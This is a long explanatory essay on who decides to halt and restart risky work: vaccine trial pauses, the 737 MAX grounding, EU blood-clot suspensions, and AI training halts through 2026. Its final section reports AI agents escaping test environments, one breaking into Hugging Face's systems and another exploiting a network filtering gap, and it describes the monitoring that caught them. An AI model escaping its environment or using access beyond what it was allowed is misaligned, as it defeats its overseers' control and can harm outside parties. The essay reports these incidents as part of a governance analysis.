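The South African trial had more trouble relative to its size. The halt delayed some enrolments and second injections there, and by November the trial had recorded fewer than the five eligible COVID-19 cases it needed to count towards the main efficacy result. The nine lost days may have contributed slightly to the shortfall, but a trial of about 2,000 people was always likely to record cases slowly.

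The pause did not delay the main result by much. Oxford planned its first analysis for when 53 people who had received two full doses of either the vaccine or the control had caught COVID-19. Infections rose so quickly in Britain in October that there were 98 such cases by the time the researchers closed the data. Britain authorised the vaccine on 30 December 2020. Without the pause, it might have done so up to six days earlier, though the real delay was probably shorter. Even a few days would have been valuable at the height of a winter wave.

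### What the American hold cost

The American hold began nine days into the trial and lasted almost seven weeks. The few people who had already received a first injection were due a second four weeks later, between 25 September and 4 October. They could not have received it before 23 October, so they were at least 19 days late. New enrolment stopped during the hold and finished on 15 January 2021, according to the full trial results published by Falsey and colleagues. At the same pace without the hold, enrolment would have finished around the end of November.

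AstraZeneca announced the first results on 22 March 2021. The vaccine had prevented 79% of symptomatic cases, based on 141 infections. Falsey and colleagues later reported that it prevented 74% overall and 83.5% among people aged 65 and over. Serious adverse events were about as common in the vaccine group as in the placebo group.

If every date had been 47 days earlier, the results would have arrived on about 3 February. They might have come even sooner, because American infections peaked in early January. Without the hold, many more volunteers would have been fully vaccinated by then, and the trial would have collected its cases faster. But AstraZeneca might have lost some of that time anyway to manufacturing or paperwork. A delay of six to ten weeks seems a reasonable guess.

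The hold probably also made the trial harder to run. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, which gave volunteers who qualified for either a good reason to ask which injection they had received and leave if it was the placebo. Without the hold, enrolment would have finished before these authorisations.

Outside the United States, the most important loss was information about older people. Only five of the COVID-19 cases in Voysey and colleagues' main analysis were in people over 55, too few to estimate how well the vaccine protected that age group. Germany's vaccine committee cited the lack of such data on 28 January 2021, when it recommended the vaccine only for people under 65. It dropped the limit in early March because of new evidence from Britain. American results in early February could have shortened that restriction by about a month, when many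 old people were dying and vaccine was scarce. Accounts of the hold rarely mention this harm, perhaps because it fell on countries whose own regulators had not imposed the hold.

### Why the United States never authorised the vaccine

The FDA never authorised the AstraZeneca vaccine. The company first planned to apply for emergency authorisation soon after the March results, later began preparing an application for full approval instead, and announced in November 2022 that it would no longer seek US approval.

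It is easy to draw a line from the hold to this outcome, but several other problems would have arisen without it:

- The dosing mistake in Britain made the Oxford results hard to interpret. The vaccine prevented 62% of cases after two full doses and 90% after a half dose followed by a full one, and nobody had planned to test the second combination. American officials had good reason to wait for the American trial.
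- Hours after AstraZeneca announced the 79% figure, the trial's safety monitoring board complained that the company might have used outdated data. AstraZeneca published a revised figure of 76% three days later. The change was small, but the public rebuke was embarrassing.
- At the end of March, news broke that a factory in Baltimore had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with ingredients of AstraZeneca's. The government then moved production of the AstraZeneca vaccine out of the plant.
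- Denmark and Norway had suspended the vaccine on 11 March because of the rare blood clots, and other countries followed.

The hold removed the company's chance to win authorisation before most of this happened. Johnson & Johnson announced its results on 29 January 2021 and received authorisation 29 days later. If AstraZeneca had produced good results on 3 February and moved at the same speed, it would have been authorised around 4 March, a week before the Danish suspension. With results in January, it might have been authorised a month or more before the suspension.

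Earlier authorisation would probably have done some good, though less than the government's order for 300 million doses suggests. In late April 2021, the White House said that about 10 million doses still needed an FDA quality check and another 50 million were at earlier stages of production. Earlier authorisation might therefore have added about 10 million doses to the American supply in March and April, if the Baltimore factory's products had passed inspection. Those doses would have helped while most adults were still waiting to be vaccinated. But by 1 April, Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, had told Reuters that the country might not need the AstraZeneca vaccine at all.

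The hold was therefore one reason the vaccine was not authorised, and perhaps a necessary one, but not the main one. A vaccine with clean data, reliable manufacturing and no blood clots could still have been authorised after a seven-week delay. Johnson & Johnson's trial also stopped in October 2020, and its vaccine was in use by March 2021.

The FDA's review had few visible benefits to offset these drawbacks, beyond safeguards like those Britain and India had put in place within days. Its search of older trials could not have detected a risk of one in 550,000, though the agency couldn't have known in advance that the risk was so small.

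### A volunteer's lawsuit

One American volunteer's experience shows a limit of the protections that came with the restart. Brianne Dressen, a preschool teacher in Utah, received a single injection in AstraZeneca's trial on 4 November 2020, 12 days after the hold ended. She says that tingling began within hours and that she developed a lasting, disabling nerve condition. Her diagnosis was a neuropathy (damage to nerves outside the brain and spinal cord), not the myelitis that had stopped the trial.

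In May 2024, Dressen sued AstraZeneca in federal court for breach of contract. According to her complaint, the consent form promised that the company would pay the medical costs of research injuries, and the company had offered her $1,243.30. AstraZeneca argued that it was immune under the PREP Act, a federal law that protects makers of emergency medical products from most injury claims. In November 2024, the judge ruled that this immunity did not extend to breach of contract and allowed her claim to proceed. The judge did not decide whether the vaccine caused her illness or what the company owes her.

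Dressen's complaint is about money, not the decision to restart. The FDA had insisted that volunteers learn of the British volunteer's illness before accepting an injection, and a volunteer can reasonably accept such a risk if someone else has agreed to pay for any resulting harm. She had to go to court to find out whether the promise to pay was enforceable.

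## How regulators have tried to decide together since, 2020 to 2026

On 18 November 2020, less than four weeks after the FDA let AstraZeneca's trial resume, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again after 20 months on the ground. Most of the world had also grounded the plane, and each country's ban stayed in force until its own regulator lifted it.

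### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. China grounded its fleet the day after the second crash, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on 12 March. The FAA defended the aircraft until 13 March, when it also banned flights.

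Aviation regulators usually rely heavily on each other. The authority in the country where an aircraft was designed examines it in full, and the others check selected points before accepting the result. For Boeing that authority is the FAA, so its decision would normally have largely settled the matter.

But the FAA's approval of the original design was part of what had gone wrong. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. In October 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about what the software did. Foreign regulators who accepted the FAA's second approval without examining it would have been trusting a process that had just failed.

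EASA therefore set its own conditions in 2019. It would approve every design change itself, review the flight controls more broadly than Boeing's changes required, and wait until pilots were properly trained and investigators understood both accidents. About 20 of its experts worked on the aircraft for around 20 months, according to EASA (2020).

| Authority | Cleared the 737 MAX | Days after the FAA |
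|---|---|---|
| FAA (United States) | 18 November 2020 | 0 |
| National Civil Aviation Agency (Brazil) | 25 November 2020 | 7 |
| Transport Canada | 18 January 2021, effective 20 January | 61 |
| EASA (European Union) | 27 January 2021 | 70 |
| Civil Aviation Authority (Britain) | 27 January 2021 | 70 |
| Civil Aviation Administration of China | 2 December 2021 | 379 |

Even in the United States, airlines could not fly the aircraft again after the ban ended until they had completed the repairs and training that the FAA had ordered, as the agency's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) explains. The FAA notified foreign authorities the day it lifted its own ban, in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020), but it could not lift their bans.

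Each authority also had some power over foreign airlines, because it controlled its own airspace. An American airline could fly the 737 MAX from Miami to New York in December 2020, but not to Paris until EASA had agreed. EASA's *Safety Directive 2021-01* (2021), which replaced its directive of March 2019, bound foreign organisations that held an EASA certificate. The FAA kept a similar safeguard in its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), under which it could address access to American airspace if a foreign authority let its airlines fly the aircraft without the new design or something equally safe.

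The aviation regulators shared far more evidence than the drug regulators had in the vaccine trials. American, European, Canadian and Brazilian officials evaluated the new pilot training together, and European and Canadian test pilots flew the modified aircraft themselves. In a statement carried by FlightGlobal (2020), the FAA described an "unprecedented level of collaborative and independent reviews" by authorities around the world.

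In the end, the regulators required nearly the same fixes. EASA also let crews switch off a stick shaker (a warning device that vibrates the control column) if it went off by mistake, and it temporarily barred using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. Canada, too, let pilots silence the stick shaker.

Patrick Ky, EASA's director, said that his agency had worked "in full independence of Boeing or the Federal Aviation Administration", according to ARY News' *Boeing 737 MAX safe to return to service in Europe* (2021). He was defending his own agency, but the extra conditions are some evidence that it did more than review the FAA's work. The second review may also have had effects beyond the listed fixes, because Boeing and the FAA knew that sceptical foreign engineers would examine the redesign and so had a reason to get it right the first time.

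The effect of China's extra year is harder to judge. Chinese officials had said they wanted to be satisfied about the design changes, the training and the accident findings, but China was also in a trade dispute with the United States. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the aircraft again until January 2023, more than a year after their regulator cleared it.

Some of the lost trust had returned by January 2024. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 that month, the FAA grounded aircraft with the same kind of panel, and EASA adopted the FAA's order.

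### Blood clots and the AstraZeneca vaccine in Europe

Regulators had almost two years to examine the 737 MAX, but in March 2021 European governments had only days to decide about a vaccine that millions of people were waiting for.

The European Union authorised the AstraZeneca vaccine in January 2021, on the advice of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Every member state could then use the vaccine, but each government ran its own vaccination programme and could choose not to include it. A country could therefore stop and restart injections without the EMA's permission.

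Denmark, Norway and Iceland stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine on 11 March 2021 after reports of blood clots in recently vaccinated people. Germany, France, Italy and Spain stopped on 15 March, and more than a dozen European countries had paused by the next day. Poland and Britain were among the countries that kept using it. Nicola Magrini, the head of Italy's medicines agency, told *La Repubblica* that Italy's pause was a political choice, made because Germany, France and others had stopped.

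The EMA gave its first full assessment on 18 March. About 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine by then, and they had no more blood clots overall than expected. But the agency found an excess of one rare kind, in the veins that drain the brain. Among people under 50, it would have expected about 1.35 such cases within 14 days of vaccination, and doctors had reported 12. Many of these patients also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form, which made the pattern more unusual. The EMA concluded that a link was possible but unproven, and that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks.

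Germany, France and Italy resumed vaccination the next day. The countries had pooled their reports, an agency had assessed them within a week, and governments had acted on its advice, so the joint review seemed to have worked. But France restarted only for people aged 55 and over, and other countries soon set their own limits.

| Country | Decision | Date in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 55 and over | 19 March |
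| Finland | 65 and over | 24 March |
| Germany | Generally 60 and over | 30 March |
| Italy | Recommended for over-60s | 7 April |
| Britain | Another vaccine preferred for under-30s, later under-40s | 7 April and 7 May |
| Denmark | No further use | 14 April |
| Norway | No further use | 12 May |

Germany's limit was an especially awkward reversal, since until early March its vaccine committee had recommended the vaccine only for people *under* 65.

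On 7 April the EMA decided that the clots with low platelets should be listed as a very rare side effect, affecting roughly one vaccinated person in 100,000. Most reported patients were women under 60, but the agency did not recommend an age limit, partly because more younger women had received the vaccine in some countries. European health ministers met that evening but could not agree on a common limit.

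The countries set different limits on much the same evidence, partly because the vaccine's benefit depended on how common infections were where people lived. Later in April the EMA published estimates by age and infection rate. For every 100,000 people in their twenties who received the vaccine, about two would develop the clots. Vaccinating them would prevent about 64 hospital admissions over four months when infections were common, but only about four when infections were rare. For people over 80, the benefits were far larger than the risk at any infection rate.

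These figures help explain Denmark's decision. Danish officials said they basically agreed with the EMA's assessment, but Denmark had its epidemic under control, had already vaccinated many of its oldest people and could get other vaccines. Denmark estimated the risk of the serious side effect at about one in 40,000, higher than the EMA's figure, and accepted a delay of some weeks to its vaccination programme. Søren Brostrøm, the head of the Danish Health Authority, said he would not hesitate to use the vaccine if the epidemic were worse.

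Norway had also kept its injections on hold, and in April it lent about 200,000 unused doses to Sweden, which gave the vaccine to people aged 65 and over. The two neighbours could sensibly make opposite choices, and the doses still reached people who were likely to benefit.

This probably doesn't explain every limit, though. France set its age limit at 55 and Germany at 60, and differences in their infection rates did not obviously justify the gap. Officials also had to choose a round number quickly, with few cases in each age group, and to consider which vaccine the public would accept.

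### The EU's joint rules for clinical trials

The vaccine suspensions concerned a medicine already in general use. For trials, the European Union now has a procedure for member states to assess safety together, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/20* (2022). This is closer to what was missing in September 2020, when several regulators each had to find out about one British patient. The procedure began to apply on 31 January 2022, together with the EU's trial regulation, which had been adopted in 2014 but only took effect that day.

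Suppose Oxford's vaccine were new today and a sponsor tested it in France, Germany and Spain. The safety procedure would run as follows:

1. Once a second country has authorised the trial, any member state has seven days to volunteer as the *safety assessing member state* for the vaccine's active substance. The country leading the review of the trial application, called the *reporting member state*, chooses among the volunteers, or appoints a country if nobody volunteers.
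2. The sponsor reports each suspected unexpected serious adverse reaction to a European database, within seven days if it is fatal or life-threatening and otherwise within 15.
3. The safety assessing state screens the database at least every 15 days, and more often if little is known about the substance.
4. If it finds a concern, it has up to 15 days to submit an initial assessment, and it must alert the other countries without undue delay. It can ask the sponsor for more data. If the sponsor does not even acknowledge the request in time, the safety assessing state tells the others to consider action.
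5. It can recommend measures such as a suspension. The other countries must take "due account" of its concerns and should coordinate their response.

One member state follows a substance through every EU trial, whoever the sponsor is, and its review also covers illnesses outside Europe. All the member states can read its assessments. This arrangement would have solved some of the problems of 2020.

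However, the routine deadlines are slow for an emergency. A non-fatal illness could take 15 days to reach the database, another 15 to come up in a screening and 15 more to assess, 45 in all. In 2020, Britain stopped and restarted its trial within six days. The 45 days are an outer limit, because the safety assessing state has to work faster if participants' safety requires it. Even so, the sponsor would probably still be the first to stop a trial.

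The safety assessing state also cannot order anyone to stop. Under Article 8 of the 2022 rules, any country may "at any time" take its own measures on its territory.

### Who must agree before a suspension or a restart

Article 77 of the 2014 regulation gives countries the power to take those measures. A country that has good reason to think a trial no longer meets the regulation's requirements may suspend it, revoke its authorisation or require changes. Unless it needs to act immediately, it must first ask the sponsor or the investigator for an opinion, which is due within seven days. It must tell the other countries immediately after acting, but does not have to consult them beforehand.

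Neither Article 77 nor the 2022 rules set out how a suspension ends. Presumably the country that imposed it decides when to lift it, as India's regulator did in 2020.

Halts by the sponsor fall under a separate rule, Article 38, in the chapter *Start, End, Temporary Halt, and Early Termination of a Clinical Trial*. A sponsor that halts a trial because its balance of benefits and risks has changed needs authorisation to restart. It has to apply for the restart as a "substantial modification" of the trial, as it would for a major change to the protocol. If the halt had nothing to do with that balance, the sponsor can restart without authorisation and inform the authorities within 15 days, according to *Temporary halt*, published by the Dutch authority CCMO.

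*Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (EUR-Lex, 2014) defines a temporary halt as an interruption "not provided in the protocol", so the Oxford pause might not have counted as one. A sponsor whose protocol required a pause after certain illnesses could argue that it had not halted the trial in the legal sense. A regulator would probably find this unconvincing, and could suspend the trial under Article 77 if the sponsor pressed the argument.

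When a restart does need authorisation, the reporting member state leads the assessment, even if a different country has been monitoring the vaccine's safety, and it can ask that country for help. It drafts a report within 19 days, the other countries have 12 days to comment, and it finishes the report within another seven. Each country then has five days to decide.

If the reporting state rejects the restart, the rejection applies in every country, but if it accepts, another country can still refuse on a short list of grounds. Under *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), these include the safety of participants. A country that refuses has to explain why to the Commission, the sponsor and the other states. If a country does nothing within the five days, the reporting state's conclusion becomes its own.

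So the EU has a joint procedure for restarts, but it makes keeping a trial closed everywhere easier than reopening it everywhere. Including six days to check the application, the steps add up to 49 days, two more than the American hold lasted in 2020. Questions to the sponsor can add 31 days, and expert consultation on a biotechnology product such as Oxford's vaccine can add another 50. Countries can decide sooner, and in a pandemic they surely would.

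The Commission wants to shorten this. In December 2025 it proposed a European Biotech Act that would give the reporting state 28 days from the application to finish its report, and the other countries only three of those days to comment. The Council of the European Union's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act* (2026) also shows a bigger change. A country could no longer refuse a modification, including a restart, because of its own view of participants' safety. It could still refuse if its ethics committee gave a negative opinion valid for the whole country, if the trial broke certain national laws, or if participants would get worse treatment than is normal there.

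Article 77 would stay as it is. A country that thought a restart dangerous might therefore have to accept it and then suspend the trial on its own territory. This would put the burden on the objecting country to show good reason for stopping a trial, which may be what the Commission intends. National governments were still discussing the trial provisions in July 2026, according to a meeting notice from the Council of the European Union (2026). In late November, Redacción Médica's *La industria farmacéutica ve en la Ley de Biotecnología una palanca* (2026) described the law's effects as still to come.

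No halt under the current rules seems to have become as well known as Oxford's, so it is hard to judge how the safety procedure performs under pressure. In routine work, member states still seem to disagree more than they would like. HMA's *Clinical Trials Coordination Group (CTCG)* describes a pilot scheme for joint scientific advice by Europe's medicines agencies, with one aim being to minimise "avoidable divergences". The Commission's proposal would also require countries to cooperate in a spirit of "mutual trust and reliance", which suggests that they do not always do so now.

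### Cooperation beyond the EU

Britain had left the European Union by the time these rules applied, and they never covered the United States, Brazil, India, Japan or South Africa. The main forum for regulators from different continents is the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA), a voluntary group of agency heads. Its members include the FDA, the EMA, the MHRA, Anvisa and Japan's agency.

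ICMRA can arrange meetings, publish joint statements and help its members agree on what evidence to ask for. In 2020 it held workshops on which animal data a COVID-19 vaccine needed before its first tests in people and on how to design the large trials. The workshops were useful because a developer that satisfied one agency's requirements had a better chance of satisfying the others'. But ICMRA cannot authorise, suspend or restart a trial, or force a member to share a confidential file. The MHRA and the FDA both belonged to it in 2020, but they had not discussed the September case with each other by mid-October.

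New clinical trial regulations came into force in Britain on 28 April 2026, but they do not appear to have changed who decides on a restart. In *When is a clinical trial halt not a clinical trial halt?* (2022), the MHRA already expected sponsors to notify it of a temporary halt through a "substantial amendment" and then to ask for permission to restart. The current term is "substantial modification", as in the EU, but the sponsor still applies to the MHRA, and no foreign regulator has a formal say.

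The MHRA also publishes a timetable for urgent safety measures, which sponsors may take before getting approval. In an MHRA flowchart, the sponsor phones an assessor by the third day and sends written notice by the seventh. A sponsor that stayed silent for two days, as AstraZeneca did in September 2020, would still be within those deadlines.

### Separate or joint decisions

The best argument for separate decisions is that regulators make mistakes, as the FAA did with the original 737 MAX. In another example, doctors in Norway and Germany, working separately, found antibodies in their patients that explained the blood clots. The Norwegian team announced on 18 March that it suspected the vaccine. The EMA called the link unproven that day, but reached a similar view almost three weeks later.

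But these examples support separate investigations more than separate decisions. The Norwegian doctors' discovery would have been just as valuable if one European body had decided about the vaccine for everyone. And a government that copies its neighbours, as Italy's did on 15 March, adds no new evidence.

Local differences are a better reason to let each country decide for itself. Without disputing the EMA's science, Denmark could give up a vaccine that a country in a severe wave badly needed. People also have some right to be ruled by officials they can hold to account, especially when those officials are deciding how much risk to impose on them.

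This argument for letting each country judge alone is strongest when a country bears the consequences of its own choice. A Swede who developed a clot after being vaccinated in Sweden did not make Norwegians less safe. Aircraft cross borders, but a country that disagreed with the FAA could protect most of its people by closing its airspace to the 737 MAX. The argument is much weaker where a country can't shut out the effects of its neighbour's decision.

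Joint decisions have an advantage when the harm is rare, because a small country that relies only on its own records could easily miss a danger or overreact to a chance cluster. Denmark had given the AstraZeneca vaccine to about 150,000 people when it stopped using it. If the true rate of the clots was one in 100,000, there was a 22% chance that Denmark would have seen no cases. Among 20 million people, there would be about 200 cases.

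Sharing work is also faster and takes up less of scarce experts' time, although the 737 MAX shows that regulators sometimes have good reason to do the work separately. A joint decision is also easier for the public to follow. In polls that YouGov took after the March suspensions, more than half of people in Germany and France regarded the AstraZeneca vaccine as unsafe, up from about four in ten the month before. News of the clots would have worried people anyway, but seeing governments stop, restart and choose different age limits probably worried them more.

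On balance, regulators have done best when they have shared all the evidence and had more than one team examine it. Whether they should also share the decision depends on what they disagree about. If they disagree on the facts, as over whether a redesigned aircraft is safe, it makes sense to keep the halt in place until they understand why they disagree. If they agree on the facts and differ only in what they have to gain, as Denmark and its neighbours mostly did, a single decision would make some of them worse off.

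## Halts on AI training and who may end them, 2023 to December 2026

In the disputes over the 737 MAX and the AstraZeneca vaccine, each regulator had clear legal authority to stop an activity on its own territory and to let it resume. Governments have very little such authority over AI training. So far, every halt has been a single company's decision about its own work.

Training gives a model its abilities. Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success. A training halt would stop one or both stages for models above some level of computing power or capability. It might follow a worrying test result or an accident, or governments might impose it in advance because they expect the next models to be dangerous.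 People could usually keep using existing models.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, set out an early plan in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023):

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
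4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only if it meets certain safety thresholds.

"Coordinated Pausing", a 2023 paper, described four versions of a scheme in which AI developers pause work when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model. Developers could pause voluntarily, with public pressure as the only incentive. They could agree among themselves to pause under set conditions. They could use the same auditor and agree to pause if any one company's model failed its tests. Or the law could require both the tests and the pause.

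The plan to extend a pause from one developer to the rest resembles what happened in September 2020, when one illness in Britain stopped trials on several continents. The plan makes sense because rival companies train their models in similar ways, so a dangerous ability in one model is some evidence about the others, just as an illness in one trial was some evidence about the other trials.

It is harder to specify when the pause should end than when it should start, because a failed test is a fairly definite event, but someone has to judge whether the precautions are good enough to resume. If pausing is voluntary, each developer would presumably judge for itself. In the stricter versions, a shared auditor or a regulator could decide, but developers would then have to accept that an outsider could keep their training paused.

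Official guidance from the same year was more limited. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* suggested that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause development if those safeguards were not in place. The advice applied to each company's own policy, so a pause at one company would not have stopped its rivals.

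### Treaty drafts and their restart clauses

Others wanted governments to impose a halt by treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and drew on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both treaties let a member leave on about three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. An AI treaty with the same clause would let any country end the halt for itself without having to show that training had become safe.

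The most detailed recent proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) could wipe out humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They define the halt by the number of calculations that go into training a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP:

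| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |

The ban would cover models well short of today's best. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The coalition would enforce this by tracking AI chips and forbidding anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored site. If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but would have much more difficulty breaking the ban.

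An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Scher and colleagues expect it to admit other powerful states, but want to limit how many parties have to agree to a change so that the coalition can respond quickly. The halt would last until AI development was no longer "catastrophically dangerous", potentially for decades. They suggest that the conditions for lifting it may include:

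- a strong field of alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as people intend) with years of success at solving such problems;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI; and
- a single, globally monitored development project that proceeds with caution.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate. In the main text, they don't give a voting rule for lifting the halt or say who would decide whether a consensus exists.

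The missing voting rule would affect who could end the halt. On a council of two, a majority requires both members, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place. If a third country joined and the council decided by simple majority, the other two members could outvote the United States or China on whether its rival may resume training. Neither would be likely to accept that, so the council would probably need to give both a veto.

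The power to change the thresholds is nearly as important as the power to lift the halt. Raising the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP would allow training runs a hundred times as large while the agreement formally stayed in force. Fixed thresholds would also loosen the halt over time if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. They therefore propose restricting research into better training methods too, one of the most intrusive parts of their plan.

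A related draft treaty accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its first article, quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), commits members not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and to prevent others from doing so within their borders. Members also may not permit activities that "materially advance" towards it, because nobody knows how much more progress would be enough to reach it. The article sets no end date and no condition for lifting the ban. The 2026 paper points out that the book's case for a treaty, or for enacting one now, is far less developed than its case that superintelligence is dangerous.

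A public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, has a simpler restart clause. According to Scher and colleagues, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Again, it is unclear who would decide that scientists agree, or how many dissenters would be enough to keep the ban in place.

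These conditions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restart. In 2020, British reviewers had "insufficient evidence" about what caused one woman's illness and let the trial resume. Under either set of conditions, insufficient evidence would keep AI training halted. That burden of proof is defensible if the danger is human extinction, since most people at risk never volunteered, but it could also keep a halt in place long after it was useful. AI researchers disagree widely about the danger now, and a halt would stop them from running some of the experiments that might resolve the disagreement.

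### The company halts of 2026

The actual halts were much smaller.

| Company and work halted | Length | Who decided on the restart | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI | Better-secured research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, training and evaluation of its most capable models | Announced 25 September, ended 1 October | OpenAI | Confidence in "additional safeguards" |
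| Anthropic, pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic | A higher standard of alignment and security |

OpenAI's summer pause followed a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives another reason for the pause, which is early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under those rules, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

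OpenAI restarted work gradually, checking whether each research job could safely resume and giving priority to safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs provided "more evidence of alignment". The company did not publish a measure of how much evidence would be enough.

A smaller escape led to the September pause. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, an agent looking for information exploited a gap in network filtering and reached a public chatbot outside its isolated environment. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The Beijing report dates the incident to 20 September, five days before OpenAI announced the pause. The Reuters story carried by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security,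 no internet access*, gives 2 September, probably by mistake.

OpenAI said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It restarted training on 1 October, after tightening security, and barred frontier training from using the internet. But it abandoned the run in which the escape happened and, according to the 北京商报 report, planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model from straying from its task. Starting a new run with more safeguards can therefore be safer than resuming the old one, just as a drug company might reopen testing under a revised protocol.

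The condition depended on OpenAI's own confidence, and OpenAI judged whether it had been met. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. This procedure is for releasing models, but the September restart probably followed a similar one. Neither Beaumont nor Reuters mentions any outside approval.

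Outsiders checked OpenAI's work, but their published findings came three weeks after the October restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. If the October restart had needed METR's agreement, those vulnerabilities might have delayed it, or they might have been minor enough to fix while training continued.

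OpenAI seems to want a more demanding procedure in future. Three days before the October restart, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the restart probably did not depend on one.

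Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced the company's delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*; no accident had prompted it. According to the relevant paragraph, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The paragraph does not define the new standard.

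Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if necessary and has given evaluators employee-like access. These evaluators may be well placed to judge whether the company meets its standard in January, but the paragraph announcing the delay does not give them a role in deciding when it ends.

Anthropic has also adopted a halt that ends automatically. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait is easy to verify and hard to prolong out of excessive caution, but it ends on schedule even if evaluators have just found something alarming.

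Amodei wants to slow AI progress down, whereas Scher and colleagues want a halt. Lotz quotes Amodei as calling a halt to AI progress "infeasible and undesirable".

Some critics think companies should not make these decisions at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and preparing to sell shares. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports several of Amodei's proposals for a law but considers even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". An independent regulator with a low safety standard would therefore satisfy Karpf's concern about who decides but not Mowshowitz's concern about the standard itself.

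AI companies know their own models best, as Oxford knew its vaccine. But Oxford also had to convince regulators, while OpenAI needed no regulator's permission to resume training.

### What governments can do now

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest relevant law, but it mostly regulates what companies put on the market. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

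Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93, which provides for restrictions and recalls, has no procedure for lifting them.

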